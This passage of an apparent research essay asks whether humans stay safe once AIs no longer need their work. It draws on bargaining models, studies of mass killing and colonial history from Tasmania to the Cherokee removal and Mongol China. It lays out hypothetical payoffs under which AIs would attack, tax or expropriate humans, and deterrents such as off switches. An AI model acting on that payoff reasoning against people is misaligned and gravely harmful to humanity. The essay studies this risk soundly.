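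Animals we can communicate with are a less comforting comparison. A sheepdog understands commands, does skilled work and gets food and shelter in return. But it can't refuse the job or look for another farmer, and its owner decides whether it will have puppies. Slave-owners could talk to the people they enslaved, who were as intelligent as they were, and still didn't pay them. Communication makes it possible to use someone's labour, but the worker is paid fairly only if the stronger party can't compel the work. The owners in both cases resemble Thompson's patient autocrat more than they resemble an employer.

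We also have no machines that can do everything an ant can do. If we could build cheap mechanical ants that obeyed instructions, we would have less reason to negotiate with real ones, even if they could talk. So the comparison supports Grace's argument as long as people can do things that AIs can't easily build machines to do.

Ants that could talk could also sell their departure. A builder who wanted the land under their nest would pay them to leave, but never more than it would cost to exterminate them, even if the nest were worth far more to them. If people had no useful work to offer, their bargaining power would likewise depend on how much trouble they could cause.

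Goldstein writes that models of war and bargaining, including his own, have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power grows.

### If human output is worth nothing

If AIs could make everything they want without people, the gain from each exchange of work in Salib and Goldstein's game would fall from 3 to zero. The payoffs would then be those in the first table, where both sides attack. AIs might still buy land or minerals for a while, since war could destroy some of what they wanted. After that, contracts would no longer give them a reason to keep the peace.

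The remaining deterrent would be the damage people could do. If human defences reduced the gain from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to less than 3,000, AIs would do better by leaving peaceful humans alone than by attacking them. Peace would then be possible without trade, as long as each side expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein recommend investing in defence for this reason, and point out that even an unreliable off switch for AIs would lower the expected gain from an attack. These measures would help only against AIs that people could still hurt.

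All three of Thompson's cases fail if people have land instead of labour. Suppose the land yields 100 a year whoever holds it. An AI that seized it would get 100 this year and every later year, so *S* and *s* would be equal and the left side of the condition would be zero. Taxing the owners would always bring in less than seizing the land, however patient the AI was. People could flee to a rival AI, but they couldn't take the land with them.

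In the third case, people could no longer threaten AIs by refusing to work. An AI that wanted nothing from people would ignore them, and one that wanted the land would take it. Only the version of the argument based on government sanctions would still hold, because it depends on people's ability to punish theft rather than on what they can produce.

Thompson's last suggestion is that if a self-sufficient AI harmed people by accident, for example through pollution, they could bribe it to do less harm. The worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But if the AI wanted nothing they owned, they would have nothing to bribe it with. If it did want their land, it would accept part of the land as a bribe only if the rest was not worth seizing.

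## Whether economic need has restrained mass killing

Salib, Goldstein and Thompson all expect a strong party to treat people better when it profits from their work. If they are right, mass killing should have been more common where people's labour was worth little or their land was worth a lot, and less common where the stronger party depended on the people it could have killed. Economists and political scientists have looked for all of these patterns, mostly in data on states since 1945.

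### Fewer people to share with

Esteban and colleagues reason that a ruling group that kills members of another group shares the country's future income with fewer people, but loses what the victims would have produced. They therefore predict more killing where most income comes from natural resources and people's work adds little to it.

A simplified game makes this more exact. It leaves out the decision to go to war, which Esteban and colleagues also model. The rulers first decide whether to kill the other group. Whoever is left then works. Finally, the country divides its resource rents equally among everyone still alive, and the other group's members pay the rulers a tax on their earnings. Killing the whole group pays if

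*R/N > t + c*

where *R* is the yearly resource rents, *N* is the population before the killing, *t* is the yearly tax from each member of the other group, and *c* is the cost of the attack per victim, spread over the years.

Suppose a country has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 in the other, and all 100 share rents of 200 a year, or 2 each. If each of the 40 pays 3 in tax, the ruling group would gain 80 in rents and lose 120 in tax by killing them. If machines then took over most of the work and each of the 40 could pay only 1, the ruling group would gain 80 and lose 40, before counting the cost of the attack.

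Each death also brings a larger gain than the one before, because fewer people are left to share the rents. Killing half of the group would raise the rulers' rents by 30, and killing the other half would add another 50. If each member paid 1.8 a year in tax, killing half would leave the rulers 6 a year worse off, but killing everyone would leave them 8 a year better off, so a ruler who thought only about income might reject a partial killing and still choose a complete one.

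In the earlier example of a country that conquers its neighbour, the conquerors gained little by killing beyond what they had already expropriated. Here the rulers gain much more by killing, because they can't simply take the share of the rents that each living member of the other group has.

Esteban and colleagues tested their model on countries between 1960 and 2007 and on ethnic groups within them. They found that countries with large oil incomes or diamond production were more likely to suffer mass killings, and that ethnic groups were more likely to be the victims if their region had oil or diamonds. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) surveys this and similar research.

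Groups living on good soil were also in more danger. Good soil makes farmers more productive, so this is some evidence against the idea that productive people are safe. Good soil also makes their land worth taking, and somebody else can farm it. The finding fits the view that a population is most at risk when it has something valuable that doesn't depend on its own work.

The evidence on resources is mixed. Hoeffler's survey includes an analysis covering 1960 to 1999 that found no significant relationship between genocide and natural resource income. Hoeffler also doubts that greed explains the results of Esteban and colleagues, whose data include killings by rebels as well as governments. Oil companies usually work with governments and stay out of rebel territory, so rebels who massacre people living above an oil field may have no way to sell the oil. This objection matters less for killings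 by governments, which resemble an AI society or its commanders more closely than rebels do.

### Rules that make rulers share

Esteban and colleagues also predict that mass killing is more likely where institutions limit how much of the rents rulers can keep. In the example above, the rulers would gain rents by killing the other group only because a rule gives that group 80 of the 200. Rulers who could keep all 200 would gain no rents by killing the group, and would lose the tax.

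Rulers strong enough to kill a whole group might still obey a rule about dividing income if a foreign power enforced the rule but wouldn't intervene to stop a massacre. They might also expect to lose power later, for example in an election that the other group had the numbers to win, which would give them a reason to kill before the rule took effect. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, except that the rulers fear the other group's votes rather than a rival's growing army.

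Rwanda fits this pattern in some respects. In the Arusha Accords of August 1993, its government agreed to share power with Tutsi-led rebels, who would get 40% of the soldiers and half of the officers in a combined army. The genocide of the Tutsi began eight months later. But Rwanda was also coming out of a civil war, extremists had been calling Tutsis vermin, and someone had just shot down the president's plane. The timing can't show how much the agreement contributed.

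*Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2016) describes mass killings as planned acts by groups in power. If they are planned, it makes sense to ask how a new rule would change the planners' incentives.

One such rule is a guaranteed income for people whose work AI has made worthless. The model was built to explain violence between human groups, so applying it to this case is an inference. A guaranteed income would give every person a claim on what machines produce, while the person's own work contributed nothing. In the condition above, *t* would be zero, and only the cost of the attack would count against the gain.

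The way people are paid could affect whether the owners of the machines would gain from killing them. If the owners had to pay each person a fixed sum, every death would save them that sum. If they had to pay 5% of output into a fund divided among everyone alive, they would save nothing until nobody was left to claim it. The survivors would get more, so some people might have a reason to want others dead, but people without armies are less dangerous than whoever controls the machines. Ordinary property has the same advantage when it passes to human heirs.

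One weakness of the inference is that owners strong enough to kill everyone could probably just stop paying. People would then be poor or starving, but attacking them would gain the owners no further income. A guaranteed income would create a motive for killing mainly if somebody could force the owners to pay but could not protect the people being paid.

### Whether richer countries kill less

Average income is a rough measure of how much people's work is worth. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, point out that economic development could make mass killing less or more likely. It makes workers more productive, so killing them means losing more output, but it also brings technology and organisation that make killing easier.

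One study collected 163 mass killings in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998 and recorded whether each country had one in each decade. It found the highest risk at middle incomes. But in the part of the sample with figures for both income and democracy, mass killings took place in about 24% of decades in the poorest quarter, 17% in the second, 22% in the third and 7% in the richest. So the risk falls sharply only in the richest quarter, rather than steadily as workers become more valuable.

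Democracy doesn't seem to explain all of the drop, although most of the richest countries were also among the most democratic. If the most democratic quarter of the sample is left out, the rate is still about 12% for the richest countries and 24% for the poorest, but the richer group has only ten mass killings.

Hoeffler finds only weak evidence overall that higher incomes reduce the risk of mass killing. Rich countries tend to have better courts and disciplined armies that don't live by looting, and either could protect people whether or not anyone needed their work. In the nineteenth century, higher incomes went with a higher risk, because richer states did much of their killing in their colonies.

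A national average is also a poor measure of a government's economic reason to spare a minority, which depends on what that minority produces and how much of it the government can collect. A rich country could contain a poor group whose work hardly mattered to anyone else, and the average would not show this.

### Trade with outsiders

The US Central Intelligence Agency commissioned the best-known study of why some crises end in mass killing, *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003). Harff compared 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or to "politicide", the destruction of a group for its political opposition. Harff looked for conditions a year before the killing that set those 35 apart.

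Six conditions did so. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of mass killing with the condition divided by the odds without it.

| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 |
| Low openness to trade | 2.6 |
| Rulers drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| Rulers with an ideology that justifies persecuting or eliminating some group | 2.6 |
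| Much political upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 |

For trade and upheaval, the comparison is between countries a quarter of the way down from the top of the range and countries a quarter of the way up from the bottom. A country in crisis with none of these conditions had about a 3% chance of mass killing. Low trade alone raised this to about 7%, and all six conditions together raised it to 90%.

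The trade result has the strongest statistical support of the six, but it is weak evidence that economic need protects people. Harff measured a country's total exports and imports as a share of its economy, which is a poor guide to whether the rulers needed the people they might kill. The rulers of an oil exporter, for example, can trade a great deal while needing very few of its inhabitants. Harff interprets trade openness mainly as a sign that rulers are willing to keep to the rule of law and fair business practices. If so, trade and restraint both result from the kind of government a country has, and more trade wouldn't necessarily make a bad government less dangerous.

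Rulers might also refrain from mass killing because they expect to lose foreign trade, but later evidence suggests that they usually wouldn't lose much. In annual data on 175 countries from 1970 to 2017, trade during a genocide was about 2% higher than a country's income and other circumstances would predict, which is no clear change. The data are also consistent with a loss of as much as 13%. Civil wars reduced trade by about 9%.

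Individual cases support the same conclusion. Rwanda's trade fell by about a third in 1994, but only five of 26 genocides and other mass atrocities produced a clear fall in trade. Earlier work using the same method found a clear fall in 21 of 27 wars between states. Myanmar's trade more than doubled between 2010 and 2018, a period in which its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh. Some countries imposed sanctions, but others were willing to take over the business.

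This doesn't quite refute the idea that trade deters killing. Rulers who stood to lose a lot of trade may have held back for that reason, in which case a list of genocides would include only the rulers who had correctly guessed that their customers wouldn't care. But it does make foreign trade harder to rely on as a protection, because a ruler can look at cases such as Myanmar and make the same guess.

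If trade protects people because rulers fear losing it, that protection would shrink as an AI economy became able to make everything it needs. But if trade is only a sign of lawful government, a self-sufficient AI economy might be no more dangerous than one that trades, as long as its government stayed lawful.

### People whom the enemy needs

Civil war predicts mass killing much better than income or trade does. According to Hoeffler, about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during wars within states. Armies and rebels in these wars need civilians for food, shelter, recruits and information, so the wars are a fairly direct test of whether being needed protects people.

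Economic need has restrained killing in some ways. Rebels funded by a foreign government have less need of local support, and several of the studies in Hoeffler's survey find that they kill more civilians. One of them found that rebel groups with popular support were less violent as they grew stronger, unless they also had a foreign sponsor. African governments that received more aid also seem to have driven out more refugees, perhaps because they depended less on their own people.

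These are among the best evidence for the argument, because they compare groups that do the same thing but differ in how much they need civilians. But donors may send more aid to a country because it is suffering from mass violence. And rebels who lived off gemstones or illegal drugs did not kill more civilians than others, although that money should have made them just as independent of civilians as a foreign sponsor's money would.

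Evidence on foreign sponsorship suggests that how violent a group is also depends on what its backers care about. Rebels with democratic sponsors were less violent, probably because human rights groups in those countries put pressure on their governments. Rebels with several sponsors were more violent, because no single sponsor could restrain them. So a group that doesn't need the local people may still treat them better if it needs backers who care what happens to those people. AIs that could do without most people but still depended on a few countries for chips might be restrained in a similar way, if those countries cared about everyone else.

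Being needed by one group can also make people a target for that group's enemies. An analysis of 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 found that governments were more likely to commit mass killings when they faced guerrillas, especially if the guerrillas were militarily strong and had a lot of civilian support. A government that can't find the guerrillas may attack villagers instead, because the guerrillas depend on them.

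The payoff comparison counts this under "threat removed", a term that would still apply in a world with AI. If one side's AIs still depended on human technicians, a rival might see those technicians as targets. People who stopped being useful would no longer face this kind of danger, but they would also lose whatever protection their usefulness had given them.

### What killing has cost

If mass killing destroys a country's economy, a ruler who cares about wealth should avoid it. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) reports an estimate that output per worker falls by about 10% after a genocide begins and is still that much lower ten years later. In Rwanda, output fell by 58% in 1994 and took 17 years to recover to the level it would probably have reached without the genocide.

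The genocide in Rwanda killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people out of a population of about seven million. Output fell several times further than the loss of those people's work alone would explain. War, the flight of about two million refugees and the collapse of the government must account for much of the rest. An economy that ran on machines might avoid some of these losses, because its workers wouldn't flee and production wouldn't depend on trust between neighbours. Other losses could be worse, for example if people damaged the power supply while trying to defend themselves.

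Some survivors can also gain even when the country as a whole loses. *The Legacy of Political Mass Killings* (2013) compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station inciting people to kill Tutsis with villages that couldn't. Households in villages where the broadcasts had caused more violence were better off six years later, probably because land was very scarce and the killings left more of it for each survivor. This is the trade-off in Esteban and colleagues' model, on the scale of a village.

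Hoeffler also describes a detailed survey of one area of north-western Rwanda. The researchers had found only one Tutsi there before 1994, but about 5% of the population died in the genocide. Many of the dead were Hutu whom others had envied or disliked, and they tended to own more land. Once killing had become normal, people used it to settle old quarrels and take fields from Hutu neighbours.

This supports Assadi's claim that people who rob one group may go on to rob others. It also shows that the people there didn't hold back, even though any of them might have been next. They may have expected the chance to pass quickly and wanted to act before it did.

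Whole countries can sometimes recover economically from mass killing, or even gain. Anderton and Brauer mention Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, mostly suspected communists. The groups in power seem to have become better off afterwards, and the economy grew quickly under the new government. The killing may not have caused that growth, since the government also changed its economic policy and attracted foreign aid and investment, but the case shows that a regime can kill on that scale and still prosper for decades.

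### Killing people who were useful

The Holocaust is the hardest case for the theory that economic need restrains mass killing. Germany was so short of labour during the war that by 1944 it was using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, many of whom were forced to work. Yet it was also murdering Jews who could have done the same work, including some who were already doing it.

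In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should have all the Jews there killed even if the army needed them as skilled workers in its arms factories. The ministry told him to disregard economic considerations as a matter of principle. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners, most of them forced labourers, in two days at camps in eastern Poland, after uprisings in other camps had made the SS leadership afraid of more resistance.

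Germany's need for workers did restrain its killing somewhat. The ghetto in Łódź, whose workshops supplied the German army, lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland. About two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German hands by early 1942, mostly of hunger, disease and shooting, but the treatment of prisoners improved somewhat once Germany decided it wanted them as workers. Most of the people in the Łódź ghetto were still murdered in the end. Their work delayed this only until the leadership decided that the work didn't matter enough.

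Ideology explains this better than economics does. Nazi leaders believed that Jews were a mortal danger to Germany, so killing them seemed worth almost any sacrifice. Harff distinguishes ideological killings, in which new rulers try to purify society, from retributive ones, in which a government destroys the supporters of a rebellion. The Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia were ideological, while Iraq's campaign against the Kurds was retributive. Neither kind requires the killers to expect an economic profit.

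The killing can still be planned and, in some sense, rational. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that mass killing is usually a strategy that a few leaders adopt to defeat a threat or carry out a radical plan after other methods have failed or seem impractical. In his account, popular hatred matters less than one might expect, because leaders need only a limited number of killers and a public that doesn't stop them. Some evidence from Rwanda supports this. Hoeffler cites an estimate that about 10% of the perpetrators caused 83% of the deaths.

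Valentino's view fits the payoff comparison reasonably well if the terms measure what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly thinks that a group is plotting to destroy the country will put a very large number under "threat removed", so even a correct calculation of the group's economic value will make no difference. But some goals, such as a racially pure society, don't appear in the comparison. This is why a leader can lose money, land and soldiers and still consider the strategy a success.

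The need for workers fails as a safeguard against leaders who hate or fear a group enough, and those are the leaders it would be most useful to restrain. It probably works better against rulers who have no strong feelings about a group and mainly want its land or oil. Whether AIs would be more like these rulers depends on the goals and beliefs their training gives them. Humans commanding AIs could hate or fear a group enough for the safeguard to fail.

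### From human states to AIs

Every state in these data depended on human workers, and a government that destroyed a minority still needed everyone else. So the studies compare places where particular groups were worth more or less to their rulers, and include no case in which a ruler needed hardly anyone. Harff estimates that between 1.9 and 3.5 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people died. That is among the highest shares in modern history, but the regime still wanted the survivors to grow rice.

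That makes it risky to extend the results to a separate AI society. If oil makes mass killing more likely in a country where labour still matters, the risk might not keep rising at the same rate until labour is worth nothing. It might rise much faster, because human soldiers and officials could no longer refuse. It might also level off, because a very rich society could leave people alone while giving up almost nothing.

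The correlations are also weak evidence about causes. Hoeffler suspects that many of the models show only that "bad things go together". Poverty, war, dictatorship and old hatreds tend to occur in the same places, and each makes the others worse. Harff's model flags 26 of the 35 crises that led to mass killing, but it also flags 25 that didn't, so about half of its warnings would have been false. It applies only to countries already in crisis, so it would not cover a peaceful transition to an AI economy, but it would cover one that brought down governments or started civil wars.

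The findings apply best to humans who command AIs. Such people could have the same ideologies and fears as earlier rulers, and the same interest in oil and land, with fewer people able to stop them. Harff's results would then be a reason to pay more attention to who governs, and under what limits, than to how many people still have jobs.

Much less of this applies to AIs acting on their own. A correlation between autocracy and genocide reflects how human governments work, and nobody knows whether a society of AIs would have anything similar. When a fixed income is shared among fewer claimants, each gets more. That doesn't depend on human psychology, so it could apply to AIs as well, but only if they want a larger share and can't get it more easily by taking people's property without killing them.

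## What stronger societies did to peoples they did not need

Colonial history is a better guide than modern statistics on mass killing to how a society treats people it doesn't need. Some conquerors wanted land and had little use for the people living on it, while others lived off the taxes and labour of those they conquered.

Both sides of the argument about AI cite this history. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, takes the Spanish and Portuguese conquests as a sign that a small group can take over much larger societies, though he warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Assadi replies in *The case for AI property rights* that conquerors rarely took everything, and that doing so was often a mistake.

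| Case | What the stronger side wanted | What it needed from the people | Shared law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania, 1803–1830s | Grazing land | Very little | British law, which gave them no title to land | They lost all their land, and few survived |
| Great Lakes nations, to 1815 | Furs and allies | A great deal | Treaties and alliances | They kept most of their land while rival empires needed them |
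| Cherokees, 1830s | Land for cotton, and gold | Very little | Treaties and US courts | The government expelled most of them |
| North China, 1230s | Revenue | Taxes and craft work | Mongol rule | Huge numbers died, and the survivors farmed and paid tax |
| Mexico, from 1521 | Tribute and silver | Labour and allies | Spanish law, open to native litigants | Most died, mainly of disease, and some nobles kept their estates |
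| India, from 1765 | Revenue and trade | Taxes, officials and soldiers | British rule alongside princely states | Many princes kept their thrones, and taxes were heavy |

### Tasmania

Britain began to settle Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. The Aboriginal Tasmanians, or palawa, had lived there for some 40,000 years. *Genocide in Van Diemen’s Land (Tasmania), 1803–1871* (Taylor, 2023) puts their number at about 6,000 in 1803 and just over 100, all in exile, by 1835. In *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024) worked backwards from the survivors, who numbered at least 311 in January 1831. They estimated the original population at about 3,800, 6,800 or 10,100, depending on how much disease they assumed, and they think the lowest figure is probably too low.

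The settlers wanted Tasmania's grasslands for sheep. They didn't need palawa workers, because Britain sent at least 73,500 convicts to the island over fifty years and supplied landowners with their labour cheaply. Generations of controlled burning by the palawa had helped create the grasslands, which were good pasture for kangaroos and also for sheep. Settlers who took the land got the benefit of that work and lost nothing by driving out the people who had done it.

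The palawa fought back hard. According to The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War*, their attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830, and they killed 223 colonists. An extract published by So That We Remember calls the war the most evenly matched frontier conflict in Australia's history. Their resistance didn't save them, because new colonists kept arriving to replace the dead and the palawa had no reinforcements. AIs that could copy themselves would have the colonists' advantage to a much greater degree.

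Most estimates of how many palawa the colonists killed run from about 600 to 900. If 4,000 to 7,000 people lived on the island in 1803, these killings account for about a tenth to a quarter of the decline. The share was far higher where the fighting took place. The Conversation's *Noted works* reports an estimate that colonists killed more than 600 of the 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone.

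Most of the others died of disease, hunger or fighting between displaced groups, and few children were born. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart argue that these deaths can't be separated from the loss of land, because hungry people die more easily of infections. The taking of land probably led to more deaths in Tasmania than deliberate killing did. Taylor nevertheless concludes that Britain intentionally committed genocide, citing killings, the removal of children and living conditions that could not sustain life. Other historians dispute this, pointing to governors' humanitarian aims.

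Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, but both explanations have problems.

He compares the Tasmanians to "a human group from half a million years ago" and mentions the disputed claim that they had forgotten how to make fire. Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, finds that this claim rests on a few ambiguous historical sources and has no archaeological evidence behind it. There is good evidence that Tasmanians stopped eating scale fish about 4,000 years ago, but they kept gathering shellfish and crabs. They also used fire to manage the vegetation of much of the island.

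The Tasmanians also had leaders the government could negotiate with. The island's governor, George Arthur, wrote in 1832 that it had been "a fatal error" not to make a treaty at the start, and that the Tasmanians understood treaties well (Reynolds, 2011, *An Indelible Stain?*). University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) rejects the writer Keith Windschuttle's argument that they were politically incapable of making one. Clements, in *Historic Battles and Exile in Tasmania*, describes the armistice that Arthur's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, eventually made with Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, who had led the resistance in the settled districts. The two leaders met the governor in Hobart on 7 January 1832 and sailed into exile ten days later.

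Reynolds believes Robinson promised they could return to their country. A reviewer for Australian Book Review found this convincing and called the promise "an early treaty that was broken", but according to another review in the magazine, the terms of the deal are hard to establish. No single leader could have signed for the whole island, where people lived in dozens of bands, but the government could have dealt with the bands one by one, as it finally did.

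The colonists negotiated with the Tasmanians only after the war had become expensive, and they seem to have broken the deal once the Tasmanians could no longer fight. That is a commitment problem, which lawyers would not have solved. This matters for Assadi's argument because humans have plenty of governments and lawyers to negotiate for them. They would have little to fear if the Tasmanians had lost everything for lack of anyone to do that.

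The place of exile was Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. Between 1832 and 1841 the settlement there recorded 161 deaths and only seven births of children who lived to their first birthday. In his AXRP interview, Assadi mistakenly called it Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic, but this doesn't affect his argument.

Assadi also calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", while acknowledging a small population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. That population is the main reason "extinct" is wrong. Sealers on the Bass Strait islands abducted or bargained for many of these women, and depended on their skills. *Tyereelore and Straitsmen* describes the couples as shrewd traders who survived through their joint abilities. Almost all of today's Tasmanian Aboriginal families descend from such women, according to the University of Tasmania's *Matriarchs of Survival*.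 Being useful to the sealers exposed the women to kidnapping and violence, but also helped their families survive.

The number of descendants is disputed. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Tasmania* (2022) reports that 30,000 people in the state identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. The Aboriginal activist Michael Mansell told The Examiner, in *Census surprise*, that many of them were poor white people looking for an identity. Assadi therefore has better support for doubting some claims to Tasmanian descent than for speaking of extinction.

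### Fur traders and military allies

Around 1750 France had perhaps 60,000 colonists in Canada, while Britain had more than a million further south. The French could hold the Great Lakes only with the help of the Native nations who lived there. These nations supplied furs and warriors, and in return the French gave them goods every year and mostly left them their land.

When Britain took Canada in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, thought gifts to Native nations were a waste of money because Britain no longer had to compete with France for their support. He cut the gifts and restricted the supply of gunpowder. In 1763 an alliance of Native nations captured eight British forts. Britain then restored the gifts and barred its colonists from settling west of the Appalachian mountains. The nations had lost much of their value as allies against France, but they could still inflict serious losses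 on Britain if it mistreated them.

Native nations regained some value as allies when Britain needed help against the United States. Native warriors fought beside the British in the War of 1812. British diplomats opened the 1814 peace talks by demanding a separate Native territory, but dropped the demand when it got in the way of peace. After that, no European power had much use for Native allies in the region, and American settlers wanted the land. Over the next three decades, the US government moved most of these nations further west.

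The change came later on the Canadian prairies, where the Hudson's Bay Company relied on Native people for furs and food. When smallpox spread across the plains in 1837, the company's traders vaccinated many of the people they dealt with. By the early 1880s the company no longer governed the region and the bison were almost gone. Canada had signed treaties with the prairie nations, but its officials withheld food from hungry Cree bands until they agreed to move to reserves.

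These cases fit the argument from need fairly closely, because the same peoples were treated worse as they became less useful. But over the same period settlers became more numerous and Native populations fell, so Native peoples also became less able to resist.

The contrast with Tasmania also suggests that early agreements can help. NFSA's *Reconciliation & Treaties* points out that governments signed hundreds of treaties in North America and none in Australia, where Britain treated the land as having no owner. The treaties didn't prevent enormous losses, but they left Native nations with a legal claim. Many of these nations still hold some land under the treaties, and their descendants have sued to recover more.

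### Jefferson, Jackson and the Cherokees

Assadi contrasts two American presidents' policies towards Native peoples. In his telling, Thomas Jefferson wanted them to adopt modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokees of Georgia did this successfully. Andrew Jackson then broke the government's agreements and took the land, out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers off it.

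Jefferson's policy was harsher than this suggests. The historian Michael Oberg writes that Jefferson's philanthropy "always walked hand in hand with coercion". In *Jefferson to Harrison*, a February 1803 letter to the governor of the Indiana Territory, Jefferson expected Native peoples either to become citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi. He thought they must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". He also hoped their leading men would run up debts at government trading houses, because people who couldn't pay would agree to sell land.

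Jefferson also proposed that if any tribe went to war, the government should seize all its land and drive it across the Mississippi as an example to the others. He expected this to make the other tribes obedient, whereas Assadi expects expropriation to make other groups distrustful and less willing to deal with the robber. The result depends largely on whether the other groups are strong enough to refuse, and Jefferson thought the tribes weren't.

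The pressure for land began before Jackson. *Yazoo's Settlement* describes how Georgia sold companies the right to buy millions of acres of Native land in 1789 and again in 1795. In 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that it would buy out all Native claims within the state when it could do so peacefully. The Cherokees' success as farmers made that harder, because they no longer wanted to sell.

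By the late 1820s the Cherokees had a written constitution, a newspaper, mills and plantations, some of them worked by enslaved Black people. Hundreds of Cherokees had helped Andrew Jackson win a major battle against a faction of the Creek nation in 1814. None of this protected them. Georgia declared that its laws applied to Cherokee territory, barred Cherokees from testifying in court against white people, and gave their land to its own citizens by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land, and in 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the nation and sent it west. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 people died.

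The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi than the Tasmanians. He wants humans and AIs to share a property system before one of them becomes much stronger, and the Cherokees had gone a long way towards joining their neighbours' system. They had treaties, traded in the same markets and won a case in the Supreme Court. He could reply that they never had equal rights, since they could neither vote nor testify. The history of a Cherokee group in North Carolina gives this reply some support. They lived outside the Cherokee Nation's borders, a white merchant bought land for them in his own name, and about a thousand Cherokees stayed in the region.

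### Whether removal paid

Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was irrational even for Americans, because nations further west learned not to trust the United States and fought costly wars against it. Congress first set aside $500,000 for removal, but the government eventually spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt. A war against the Seminoles in Florida, who refused to leave, lasted seven years.

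But the gains were large too. *Financing Dispossession* (2019), also by Saunt, describes how cotton planters moved onto land that had belonged to Native people only months or years before, and how the American South went on to dominate the world's cotton production for five decades. In 1836 alone the federal government took in about $25 million from land sales, although much of that land was elsewhere. The planters brought enslaved workers, so they didn't need the previous inhabitants' labour or trade. A conqueror that filled a country with its own AIs would similarly be bringing its own workforce.

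Whether removal was rational depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden, while planters, speculators and investors in New York and London took much of the profit. Removal could therefore have left the country as a whole worse off and still have had powerful supporters. The western nations' distrust did less to deter removal than Assadi's argument would suggest, and many of those nations kept signing treaties because they had no better choice.

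Money doesn't fully explain removal. Saunt places it among the first modern mass deportations, in which officials driven by nationalism and racist ideas deported people to remake their populations. Garamond Agency's summary of Saunt's book, *Unworthy Republic*, says that the government expelled 80,000 people, about 15,000 of them Cherokees. The Atlantic puts Native deaths at more than 25,000. Many Americans opposed removal, and the House of Representatives passed the Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97. If three members had switched their votes, much of this might not have happened, even though the land would have been just as valuable.

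### Peoples worth taxing

Chinese accounts of Yelü Chucai's life say that around 1230 some courtiers proposed that the Mongols kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, and that Yelü suggested taxing them instead. These accounts were written by people with reason to flatter him. Assadi presents the proposal as a settled Mongol plan, wrongly attributes the story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, and calls Yelü a Mongol nobleman. He was a Khitan, from a people who had once ruled part of north China.

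With those corrections, the story is a clear example of the payoff comparison. The courtiers argued that the Chinese were of no use to the state. Yelü replied that taxes on land, trade, salt, alcohol and iron could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 rolls of silk and a great deal of grain each year. The ruler, Ögedei, let him try, and the taxes raised what he had promised. In 1233 a Mongol general wanted to massacre the people of Kaifeng because the city had resisted. Yelü pointed out that its best craftsmen and richest families were inside, and that killing them all would gain the Mongols nothing. Ögedei spared most of the city.

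Yelü's reasoning would not have worked if the Mongols had owned machines that could farm and weave. His argument also came late. A Mongol census in the 1230s counted about a quarter as many households in north China as the previous dynasty had in 1207. Some families had fled or escaped the count, but war, famine and disease had clearly killed a great many people.

The Spanish in Mexico needed native people from the beginning. Kokotajlo estimates that Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of them from the city-state of Tlaxcala. Afterwards the Spanish wanted tribute, and workers for farms and silver mines. They found it easier to govern through existing rulers than to replace them all.

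Assadi is right that some of the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Emperor Moctezuma's daughter Isabel received a large estate with the right to collect tribute, and a later Spanish king made one of Moctezuma's descendants a count. But Cortés hanged the last Aztec emperor in 1525. Assadi also notes that Tlaxcala, a Spanish ally, kept some of its lands, while Kokotajlo writes that Spain broke its treaties with its allies. Tlaxcala kept its own council and unusual privileges, but it came under Spanish rule and had to pay tribute in maize.

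Native communities often used Spanish courts to defend their land. But the population of central Mexico fell from many millions to perhaps one million within a century, mostly because of epidemics that overwork and hunger made worse. The Spanish did not want to lose these workers. They had been more careless on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, where they worked the Taíno people so hard in gold mines and fields that the population had largely collapsed before smallpox arrived in 1518. The Spanish could replace the dead with captives from other islands and from Africa, and did, so being needed gave the Taíno little protection.

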